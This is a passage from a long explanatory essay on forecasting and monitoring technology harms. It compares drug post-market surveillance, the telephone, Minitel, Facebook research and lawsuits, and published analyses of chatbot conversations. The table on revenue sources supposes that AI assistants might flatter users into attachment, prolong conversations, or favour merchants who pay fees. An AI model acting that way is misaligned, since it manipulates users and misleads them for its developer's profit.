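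The point about attention is the most practical. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) complain that ethicists were debating brain implants that could read thoughts while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can alter moods and even personalities. The Arizona centre faced a similar choice when it received less than half of the $13 million it had proposed. It dropped its themes on environmental health and safety and on equity, and kept those on privacy and human enhancement. Yet Nordmann thought the toxicity of nanoparticles had finally given nanotechnology a genuine debate about risk. Other laboratories were studying toxicity, so the cut may have done no damage, but it shows how a centre can keep a speculative topic while dropping a present one.

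Defenders of speculation have several replies. The editors of a book on nanoethics, quoted by Nordmann and Rip, argue that disruptive scenarios deserve thought even if they are remote, because being unprepared would do more harm than raising an irrelevant concern. That is persuasive only if thinking about such scenarios takes little attention away from other problems. In *Ethics, speculation, and values*, Roache (2008) calls the issue of speculation a red herring. She argues that a ban on overly speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance, and that people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is current. Guston warned that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices.

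In his later essay, Nordmann answers that people can imagine a different world and judge whether they would want it, without pretending it is coming. He also supports more ordinary preparation, such as firefighters drilling for a plane hitting a nuclear plant because versions of such accidents have happened before. He wants historians of technology to help judge what is plausible, since they know how seldom things turn out as planned. Wilsdon, in *From foresight to hindsight*, endorses this use of history and asks what skills and institutions governments would need for it.

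The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, because Guston and Sarewitz also made studying past cases one of their four tasks. By Nordmann's standard, the warnings about emotional reliance were hardly speculative, since ELIZA had provided a precedent and companion chatbots had provided millions more. His example of what forecasters miss is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers who were watching for new energy technologies. Confiding in chatbots was also an old idea by 2024, and OpenAI's release rules focused on other risks. But the fears about GPT-2 had precedents too, in spam and fake news, and they were years early. A precedent is a good reason to test for a harm, but a developer can't predict from it when the harm will arrive or how serious it will be.

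### Harms that follow from how a company earns money

A forecaster who cannot guess what users will invent can still find out how a company intends to make money. Some economists therefore argue that AI risks are largely foreseeable when they arise from a conflict between the company's way of profiting from its model and the public interest. The company chooses its business model, often before release, and investors ask about it, so Collingridge's problem of missing knowledge is much less severe for these risks. The table applies this argument to common ways of charging for an assistant.

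| Source of revenue | What earns the company more | Harm to test for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat monthly subscription | Users who renew | Flattery and attachment that make leaving hard |
| Advertising | More time and more personal detail | Conversations that run on, and prompts to disclose |
| Fee on each sale | More completed purchases | Advice that favours merchants who pay |

The developer of the email assistant could not have known that the office worker confiding in it was going through a divorce, but could have known that his reluctance to cancel would be profitable. The developer could therefore have tested whether the assistant encouraged people to depend on it, whatever they were talking about. Similarly, Meta plans to charge a fee on sales through Muse, so testers can check now whether the agent recommends fee-paying businesses too often, without waiting for customers to notice.

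However, a developer's incentives depend on how it makes money. Under a flat subscription, the developer pays for the computing power behind every extra reply, so it gains if the office worker renews but not if he talks for three hours a night. If it switches to advertising, those three hours become valuable, and the earlier forecast is out of date. A company may also give up revenue to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, so an incentive is a reason to look for a harm but doesn't prove that the harm exists. Knowing about an incentive also doesn't give anyone the power to change it, as the long use of leaded petrol showed.

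Many harmful uses also make no money for anyone. A school pays the same for its AI tutor even if pupils have it write their answers, so the problem would not show up in the software company's business plan.

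## Medicines: what monitoring after approval catches and misses

Forecasts miss many harmful uses, so someone has to look for harm after release. Drug regulators have done this since the 1960s, calling it post-market surveillance, and they have the fullest record of what such monitoring can find. Medicines are also a close comparison because doctors routinely prescribe them for purposes that no regulator has approved.

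### Off-label prescribing

A regulator approves a drug for the conditions, doses and periods of treatment stated on its label. Prescribing it in any other way is called off-label. Doctors may generally prescribe off-label if they judge that it will help the patient, so the practice is appropriation, not misuse. But the doctor puts someone else at risk, unlike a farmer who sawed wood with his car and risked his own engine.

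Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, measured the risk of adverse events from off-label prescribing among 46,021 adults at primary-care clinics in Quebec. Unlike most records, the clinics' electronic records had a place for the reason behind each prescription. The researchers counted an adverse event when a doctor stopped a drug because of one, according to MDedge. Of 151,305 new prescriptions, 11.8% were off-label, and four in five of those lacked strong scientific evidence, Healio (2015) reported.

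Eguale and colleagues found 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 months of off-label treatment, compared with 12.5 for approved use. After they adjusted for other differences, the off-label rate was 44% higher. The excess came mainly from off-label uses without strong evidence, where the rate was 54% higher than for approved uses. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the rate was only 10% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

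The danger therefore seems to come from how little anyone knows about a use, rather than from its absence from the label. This conclusion is tentative because the margin of error for well-evidenced uses extends to 38% more events, and doctors may try unproven treatments on patients who are sicker in ways the records don't capture. The method also relies on a doctor suspecting the drug, so it would miss a slow harm that nobody connected with the treatment.

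### Why trials miss rare harms

Manufacturers test drugs in trials before approval, but a trial can reveal only those harms that are common enough to turn up among its participants. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of patients. The chance that none of the n patients in a trial suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a trial in which nobody's liver failed, statisticians set this chance equal to 5%:

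(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) stated the rule for groups of more than 30 patients and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read that an operation has had no complications.

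A trial of 3,000 people with no cases of liver failure can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial. Most of the main trials behind approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Even a trial of 1,000 patients with no cases can't rule out a risk of about 1 in 333, and a harm that takes a year to develop won't appear within six months.

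In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They found 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and 59 safety communications. These affected 71 of the drugs (32%), and the median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. Events were more frequent among psychiatric drugs and among drugs approved through an accelerated procedure.

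A 2007 law gave the FDA wider powers to monitor drugs and require new studies. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) looked for the law's effect among 560 drugs approved up to 2019. The FDA took some safety action on 23.2% of them. It acted within five years of approval on 20.7% of drugs approved before the change and 14.4% of those approved after it, a difference that might be due to chance. Among the drugs it acted on within five years, the median time from approval to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

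These counts are a poor measure of drug safety because regulators act only when a drug causes harm and someone finds it. If a regulator stopped looking, its count would fall to zero even if drugs were no safer.

### How reports become signals

After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, governments began to collect reports of suspected reactions. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. In this system, called spontaneous reporting, the regulator waits for people who suspect a drug, usually doctors or pharmacists, to write in, rather than following a fixed group of patients.

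The resulting database doesn't record how many people took each drug, so a regulator can't use it to calculate how often a reaction occurs. But the regulator can compare one drug's reports with those for all the others. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) presents a simple way to do this, developed with British data. In the invented example below, a new drug has 1,000 reports, of which 30 concern liver failure.

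| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 49,800 | 50,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a drug's reports that involve a particular reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. Liver failure makes up 3% of the new drug's reports and 0.4% of the others', so the ratio is 7.5.

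The European Medicines Agency (EMA) builds this ratio into its database system. Under a rule described in an EMA catalogue of studies, a drug and a reaction count as a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 5.1 to 11, so it passes. Three reports out of 100 would give the same ratio, 7.5, and also pass. The threshold is low because a signal is only a reason to investigate.

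Most signals are reactions that doctors already know about. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals in British reports from 1996 to 1998. About 70% were known reactions, and 13% were probably effects of the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

A ratio of 7.5 does not mean that people who take the drug are 7.5 times as likely to suffer liver failure. If doctors give it mainly to people with liver disease, liver failure will dominate its reports even if the drug is harmless. A newspaper story can also produce a signal by prompting doctors to report one reaction and not others. The ratio can also hide a harm. Suppose the new drug also causes nausea, and doctors send in 2,000 reports of it. The 30 cases of liver failure are now 1% of the drug's reports, and the ratio falls to 2.5, although the number of cases has not changed.

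Most reactions never reach the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many the reporting systems had received. The median share missing was 94% across all the studies, and 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. In Canada, doctors reported 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

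Regulators cannot multiply the reports by a standard factor to get the true number of cases, because estimates of the share that goes unreported vary too widely. The middle half of the estimates that Hazell and Shakir collected ran from 82% to 98%. At 82%, 30 reports would represent about 170 cases, and at 98%, 1,500. The reporting ratio would be unaffected if doctors overlooked all reactions to all drugs equally, but they are probably more likely to overlook a reaction that nobody has told them to expect. This is a particular problem for uses that nobody has tested.

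### Fenfluramine with phentermine

The FDA approved two appetite suppressants, phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each to be taken alone for a few weeks. In 1984 Michael Weintraub and colleagues published a trial of the two together. Doctors hoped the combination would work as well as either drug at lower doses, with fewer side effects. *Long-term weight control study I (weeks 0 to 34)* (Weintraub, Sundaresan and colleagues, 1992) tested the combination against a placebo in 121 people who were also dieting and exercising. Its sequel, *Long-term weight control study II (weeks 34 to 104)* (1992), reported that the combination remained effective for up to two years without serious adverse effects.

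In 1996, US doctors wrote more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs that made up "fen-phen", although the FDA had never approved the combination. The New York Times (1997) reported that many people took it for long periods, including some who were only mildly overweight.

Connolly, Crary and colleagues (1997), in *Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine*, describe month by month how doctors discovered the harm. In May 1996 surgeons at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota repaired a leaking heart valve in a 41-year-old woman. The valve was glistening white, like valves damaged by the drug ergotamine, but she had never taken ergotamine. Two months later another doctor learned that she had taken fen-phen for 25 months.

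Nothing more happened until January 1997, when a doctor in Fargo, North Dakota, called the clinic to ask whether diet drugs could damage heart valves. The staff who performed his heart scans had noticed 12 patients with the same peculiar valves, and records showed that all 12 had taken fen-phen. More cases came to light by chance. One former patient called her surgeon about new heart problems. A Mayo cardiologist working in another city, who didn't know about the earlier cases, asked a colleague whether anyone had linked fen-phen to valve damage.

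By the spring the doctors had 24 cases, all women. Connolly and colleagues call the link between them "serendipitous". They had not searched any database, and doctors other than the prescribers found the damage. Without a comparison group they could not prove that the drugs were the cause, but they argued that coincidence was unlikely because such valve disease is rare before the age of 50 and the valves looked unusual.

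CNN (1997) reported that the Mayo findings became public on July 8, seven weeks before their scheduled publication, because the journal's editors thought them too important to hold back. On the same day, the FDA announced 33 cases in an advisory, *Reports of Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Receiving Concomitant Fenfluramine and Phentermine* (1997), and asked doctors to report any others. The agency wrote to 700,000 practitioners and institutions. By the end of September it had 144 reports, an increase probably due more to its appeal than to new disease.

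The best evidence came instead from five surveys that the FDA received in early September. Doctors had scanned the hearts of 284 people with no obvious heart trouble who had taken fenfluramine or its close relative dexfenfluramine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997) that 32.8% of them had leaking valves that met the FDA's definition. Doctors would have expected 5% at most. On September 15 the manufacturers withdrew both drugs at the FDA's request. Phentermine stayed on sale because none of the reported cases involved someone who had taken it alone.

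Anyone who used the reports to estimate the risk would also have greatly underestimated it. Doctors had written about 14 million prescriptions for fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine since 1995. Assuming that a typical patient took the drugs for 3 to 12 months, the CDC estimated that 1.2 to 4.7 million people had been exposed. Dividing the 144 reports by those numbers gives a rate of 3 to 12 in 100,000, whereas the surveys suggested about one in three. Part of the gap arises because most of the reported patients had symptoms, while the surveys looked for people without them.

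But the surveys overestimated the risk. *Effect of fenfluramine-derivative diet pills on cardiac valves* (Sachdev et al., 2002) pooled ten later studies and found leaking valves in 12.0% of people treated for more than 90 days, compared with 5.9% of people who had not taken the drugs. That is about one additional case for every 16 people treated. For shorter treatment the figures were 6.8% and 5.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA had acted on an estimate nearly three times too high, but the harm was real, and a doubled risk of valve disease is a lot to accept for a diet pill.

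The 1992 trial found no cases among 121 people, which by the rule of three is consistent with a risk of up to about 2.5%. Given the later estimate, the true excess was probably more than twice that, so several participants may well have had damaged valves. Ordinary examinations would have missed most of them, because a doctor could hear a murmur in only 17% of the affected people in the 1997 surveys. The rule of three assumes that researchers would notice the harm if it occurred, but here they would have needed to know to scan the heart.

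Off-label use caused much of this harm, mainly because it extended treatment from a few weeks to a year. As of August 1997, the FDA had received no reports of valve disease in people who took either drug alone for the approved period, according to its *"Fen-Phen" Update* (1997). But some people who took dexfenfluramine as directed may also have been harmed. The FDA had approved it for longer treatment in 1996, while noting that trials had not established its safety beyond a year.

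The withdrawal came thirteen years after the first trial of the combination but only ten weeks after the public warning, so almost all of the delay was in noticing the harm.

### What the system depends on

A doctor's suspicion that a drug caused harm is useful only if it reaches someone whose job is to compare such reports. US doctors mostly report voluntarily, but manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. European manufacturers also send regulators regular safety reviews. These arrangements depend on manufacturers being honest. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes companies that disguised the nature of reactions when they reported them, and discusses dexfenfluramine in that context.

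Working out how often a drug causes harm requires records of who takes it and, ideally, of their health before they started. In 1997 only one of the 24 women had had an earlier heart scan. Fenfluramine is now back on the market as a treatment for rare and severe forms of epilepsy, and the FDA has learned from the lack of earlier scans. Since June 2020, when the FDA approved a restricted programme, US patients have been able to get the drug only by enrolling. The programme requires certified doctors and pharmacies, a heart scan before treatment, another every six months, and one after treatment ends (Roberts and Nayak, *Interim Results of the US Fenfluramine Oral Solution Cardiovascular Safety Registry Study*).

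The European rules go further and try to stop doctors from prescribing fenfluramine for weight loss. The EMA's *Conditions or restrictions with regard to the safe and effective use* requires controlled access to the drug for this purpose. Monitoring has continued to find harm in the approved use too. In *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation* (2026), the EMA reported new definite cases of valve disease, possibly due to the drug, among epilepsy patients. It recommended a stronger label but judged that the balance of benefits and risks had not changed.

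Finally, a regulator has to be able to do more than warn. The FDA estimated from sales that combined use of the two drugs fell by about 40% after the July 1997 advisory, so most of it continued until the withdrawal. Such a withdrawal is also fairly corrigible in Collingridge's sense, since fenfluramine could return once regulators knew which patients might benefit and how to monitor their hearts.

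### Where chatbots differ

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points to the FDA as a model for monitoring AI. It argues that governments should link data on how people use AI to reports of harm. Its suggestions include asking companies how many users they have and what people use the system for, such as therapy. The user counts would supply the denominator, and the data on uses would be something like the reason for treatment that the Quebec clinics recorded. The paper also lists obstacles, including users' privacy, commercial secrecy and open-weight models.

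A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count its users far better than the FDA could count people on diet pills. But no prescriber decides that the office worker should discuss his divorce with an email assistant, records why, or asks him to come back in three months. Prescribers did not discover the harm from fen-phen, so the lack of their records matters more than the lack of their chance to notice harm. The Mayo doctors could identify the cause because they could ask a patient what she had taken. A doctor who treats the office worker for depression may never think to ask what software he uses.

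AI assistants have no fixed dose. The CDC could compare people by how long they had taken the drugs, and found leaking heart valves in 22% of those who had taken them for less than three months and 35% of those who had taken them for at least six. A developer can count the minutes someone spends with an assistant, but an hour spent working on a spreadsheet is a different exposure from an hour spent discussing a divorce.

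AI products also change more often than drugs do. Fenfluramine was chemically the same drug in 1997 as in 1973, so doctors could add up cases from different years. A developer may replace a model within months, whereas a drug's first safety event typically took 4.2 years to appear. Suppose researchers study ten versions of an assistant, with 3,000 users each, and find no case of some serious harm. If the versions are equivalent, the researchers can pool the users, and the rule of three puts the risk below 1 in 10,000. If not, they can only say that the risk for each version is below 1 in 1,000.

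Many of the harms that people fear from chatbots have other common causes. A doctor would look for an unusual cause of a white, thickened heart valve in a woman of 41, but could easily put a man's depression down to his divorce. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, and small effects are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference that Sachdev and colleagues found, between 5.9% and 12.0%, they would need about 340 people in each group. If a chatbot raised the share of its users with depression from 20% to 21%, they would need more than 25,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting it, even though the increase would amount to 100,000 people among 10 million users.

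## Telephones and social media: uses that spread without a monitor

Drug regulators at least collect reports of harm, but no public body did the same for the telephone, France's Minitel network or social media. The evidence on how people used them therefore comes from company managers, historians, leaked documents and lawsuits. The unplanned uses of the telephone and Minitel were much of what people valued about them. More than twenty years after Facebook began, researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does.

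### Idle gossip on the telephone

The men who ran the first US telephone companies saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and expected people to use it for short, practical messages. Fischer (1990), a sociologist who studied the industry's advertising, found that customers turned it into a way to socialize despite resistance from the companies and their agents. For decades the companies advertised it for business, and then for running a household.

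Fischer's earlier article, *Touch Someone* (1988), describes a local manager in Seattle who listened in on calls from a residential exchange in 1909. He classed 30% of them as "purely idle gossip", 20% as orders to shops and other businesses, 20% as calls to the subscriber's own business, and 15% as social invitations. He had good evidence of an appropriated use, and he wanted to reduce it. Many households shared a line and paid a flat rate, so a long chat kept neighbours waiting and earned the company nothing. That was a practical reason to discourage chatting, but Fischer gives more weight to habits of mind left over from the telegraph. The industry did not seriously market the telephone for friendly conversation until the late 1920s, about fifty years after its invention.

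In *America Calling*, Fischer followed the telephone through three Californian communities. Women were especially keen users, calling to keep up with friends and organise church activities, and the telephone made rural life less lonely. His sources, which include interviews with elderly residents, are not enough to quantify that benefit.

### Minitel becomes a place to talk

France planned Minitel as an information service. In 1981 the state telephone company began giving away terminals on which subscribers could look up telephone numbers. Planners hoped they would also consult databases of every kind. Feenberg's *From Information to Communication* recounts that subscribers used the directory regularly but not much else. The heaviest users wanted to talk to one another. During the first trial, at Vélizy, they turned a facility for sending comments to the project team into a space for general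 discussion. In 1982 hackers converted the technical-support facility of an information service called Grétel into a messaging service. Its operators resisted feebly, then adopted the invention and made a fortune.

Other companies followed with "pink" messaging, in which people using pseudonyms looked for racy conversation or someone to meet. In the summer of 1985 the volume of this traffic crashed the national data network, cutting off banks and government agencies. By 1987 messaging accounted for 40% of domestic traffic hours, although only a minority of subscribers used it.

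A regulator could easily have justified a ban after the crash. But Feenberg argues that messaging encouraged and paid for later experiments in education, health and news, including a service where people discussed personal problems and asked for advice. The OECD also credits the pink services with making Minitel's launch possible. France distributed more than five million terminals within ten years, while Britain's Prestel attracted only 76,000 subscribers in its first five. The comparison can't isolate the effect of messaging, because Prestel's users had to buy their own equipment.

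Restricting a technology before anyone knows its uses can block valuable ones, and nobody in 1909 or 1981 could have said how much benefit would be lost. In the earlier worked example, with repair impossible, a blind restriction that gave up 15 in benefits was better than waiting if the probability of harm, p, exceeded 0.3. If the restriction also blocks a use that would have become one of the product's main benefits, raising the loss to 40, it is better than waiting only if 40 + 50p is less than 100p, so p has to exceed 0.8.

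These two successes are a biased sample, however, because historians have less reason to write about unplanned uses that faded away. Heavy use also doesn't prove benefit, since Minitel's traffic figures would have been just as high if many users had regretted the time they spent on it.

### The effect of Facebook on its users

The best evidence on what happens when social media arrives comes from Facebook's staged opening to US colleges, which began at Harvard in February 2004 and continued until 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the opening dates at 775 colleges to more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. This removes the effects of fixed differences between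 colleges and of national trends.

Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a typical student from the 50th percentile of distress to about the 53rd. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and their evidence suggests that the cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The estimate depends on the assumption that mental health at colleges that got Facebook early and those that got it late would otherwise have changed in parallel. The study also covers a period when Facebook was a website for students, with no phone app and, for most of that time, no news feed.

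Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested the effects of leaving Facebook. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they recruited 2,743 users and asked how much they would have to be paid to give it up for four weeks. They then randomly assigned those who would accept $102 or less to deactivate their accounts or keep using them. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family. It raised their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations but left them less informed about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than the control group did. The experiment excluded people who wanted more than $102, who may have been the most dependent on Facebook or gained the most from it.

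A much larger experiment found smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) report paying more than 35,000 people to deactivate one of the two platforms before the 2020 election. Those who stayed off for six weeks reported better emotional states than those who stayed off for one week, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, though the researchers call that analysis exploratory. Since the control groups also quit for a week, the experiment could miss any benefit that appears within days and then lasts.

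Neither experiment included children, who are at the centre of the public argument. Cheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester over three school years. They tested whether pupils who used social media more than usual in one year had more symptoms of anxiety or depression the next, and found no evidence of this in girls or boys. The result is substantial evidence against a large general effect. But a yearly survey could miss harm that comes and goes within months, and the pupils' estimates of their own use may be inaccurate.

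### Why the dispute has lasted

Platforms had exact records of use, while outside researchers mostly had to rely on people's own estimates. Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had both recorded and self-reported use and found a correlation of only 0.38 between them. Errors of that size can hide an effect. Orben and Przybylski (2019), for example, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that time with digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. If the errors in reported time are random, the true share is the observed share divided by 0.38², or about 2.8%, which is still small. But the errors may not be random, and if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use, the surveys exaggerate the link.

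By the time researchers ran good experiments on social media, almost everyone they wanted to study had already joined. Facebook had more than two billion monthly users when the 2018 experiment began. Researchers could therefore measure the effect of leaving, but not what would have happened if a person and all their friends had never joined. A teenager who quits alone may miss the group's plans, but if nobody at a school has an account, students make plans some other way. The college study is valuable because it compares whole communities, but researchers can't repeat it for Instagram.

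Averages can also hide harm to small groups. If 10% of users get worse by half a standard deviation and the rest don't change, the average change is 0.05 standard deviations, about what the 2020 experiment found. If another 20% improve by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average change is zero, even though one user in ten is considerably worse off. Beyens and colleagues (2020) found such a mixture when they questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. That 10% is about six teenagers, too few to show who is at risk.

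### What Meta's researchers found

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had both the records and the staff to study them. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published findings from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide from 2019 stated that Instagram made body-image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, a narrower group than the slide implied. Meta replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Both figures are users' own opinions about what caused their feelings, and the survey had no comparison group. They are still a signal that a regulator would have wanted to investigate, but no regulator had seen them.

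Meta also had experimental evidence. In a 2020 project with the survey company Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings that Reuters reported on in November 2025. Meta ended the project, and maintains that the method was flawed because participants' expectations had influenced their answers. That criticism is fair, but it applies to every deactivation experiment, since participants always know they have quit. Publishing the results would have let other researchers judge them, but they became public only five years later, because school districts had sued.

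### The US trials

Those districts are among thousands of plaintiffs whose cases go back to 2022, according to Bansal's *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (2026). Juries decided two cases against Meta in 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million in March. The judge ordered another $567 million in August, along with a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge let the $6 million verdict stand. Meta is appealing the Los Angeles verdict and has said it will appeal the New Mexico one.

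The largest case ended without a verdict. Four states began a trial in Oakland on August 18, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay most US states up to $17 billion over ten years. Under the terms described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them and stop notifications during school hours, and an independent auditor will check compliance. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved the deal the same day.

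Individuals and school districts can still sue (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). But companies have been settling before juries hear the evidence. A second test trial in Los Angeles ended during jury selection when Snap settled with two plaintiffs on November 2 (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Alphabet, Meta and TikTok had already settled (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026).

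None of this resolves the scientific dispute. A company may settle to avoid the risk of a larger penalty, and the Los Angeles jury's finding about one woman is compatible with a tiny average effect. The states' claims also depended partly on whether Meta had misled the public. The settlement may produce better evidence than the trials did, because it creates an independent research foundation. CyberInsider reports that Meta will give the foundation data from users who consent. Those users may differ from the ones who don't, but outside researchers will no longer have to rely on people's estimates of their own use.

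### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

In their lawsuits, the states accused Meta of building features that drive compulsive use, and a companion chatbot that keeps a subscriber talking every evening could face a similar accusation. The office worker's case is different because nobody built his email assistant for conversations about his divorce. A lawyer would have more trouble finding a feature to blame, and a settlement that removed features might not change his habit.

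Effect sizes measured for Facebook don't carry over to AI assistants. Braghieri and colleagues traced Facebook's harm mainly to students comparing themselves with other students, and an assistant doesn't show students their classmates. An assistant may instead do harm by, for example, replacing a doctor or a friend, which a Facebook deactivation experiment can't measure.

An experiment that assigns individuals at random should capture more of a chatbot's total effect than of Facebook's, because someone who gives up a chatbot doesn't lose touch with friends who still use it. It would still miss the effect on friends whom users no longer call. To measure that, a developer could survey people in every town, then introduce a new feature in randomly chosen towns first, deliberately recreating the conditions of the college study. This works only while some towns still don't have the feature.

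## What chatbot usage records show

Within three years of ChatGPT's release, chatbot companies had published large analyses of real conversations. Outside researchers studying social media have mostly had to rely on people's own estimates of their use. In the chatbot companies' analyses, emotional conversations made up 2 or 3% of the total, while a third of adults in one British survey had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Both figures can be right, because the companies counted messages or conversations and the survey counted people.

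### How software sorts private conversations

A company can't have its staff read billions of private messages, so it has a language model label them. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming defined 24 topics and had GPT-5 assign each message to one. Deming explains in his newsletter, forklightning, that a single message often makes little sense alone, while some users keep a single conversation going across many topics. The model therefore labelled one message at a time but could see the ten before it. The researchers worked with the labels without reading the messages.

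Anthropic's tool, Clio, also groups similar conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used it to look for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or decisions. A small model first discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work. A larger model rated the rest for severity and described what happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone. The researchers found that some users ask for the exact wording of romantic messages and appear to send it unchanged.

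These methods keep the researchers from reading chats, but other people at a company may still read them. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information.

Automatic labelling also produces errors. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that the researchers checked their labels against human judgement on only 149 conversations, and that the human judges often disagreed with one another. Allowing only one topic per message can also hide personal uses. If the office worker asks for help with an email to his ex-wife, a model could reasonably label the request as writing, and it would not be counted as a personal matter.

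Labelling errors matter most for rare topics. Suppose 1% of messages are about emotional matters, and a model recognises 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others as emotional. It will flag 0.9% of messages correctly and 0.99% wrongly. The company will report a share of 1.9%, nearly twice the true one, and more than half of the flagged messages will be about something else.

### What people send to ChatGPT

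The ChatGPT study used 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the sample as 1.5 million conversations, but the study's percentages are shares of messages.

In the year from June 2024, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, as these messages grew eightfold and work messages grew 3.4-fold. Deming reports that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within groups of users who had signed up at the same time, rather than from newcomers with different interests. People seem to find more personal uses for ChatGPT the longer they have it, as the theory of appropriation would predict. But OpenAI also changed the product during that year,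 for example by adding image generation, and users who start making pictures because of a new feature are not appropriating the product.

Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day. The share rises and falls with the school year, which suggests that the messages the model labelled this way were real schoolwork. The share doesn't measure how many pupils were learning and how many were copying answers.

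Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for another 0.4%, a figure that United Nations University also reports. Deming contrasts the 1.9% with a *Harvard Business Review* article that had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article relied on posts in online forums such as Reddit, where people write about what strikes them as remarkable and seldom about asking ChatGPT for a recipe. Deming is right that these conversations are a small share of messages, but Chatterji and colleagues put total traffic at 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% is about 340 million messages a week.

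OpenAI now updates its usage figures regularly. The October 2026 edition of *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September and excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Writing fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical advice is now the most common use at 28.1%, almost the same share as in the 2025 study. About one message in five is a request to look something up (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*).

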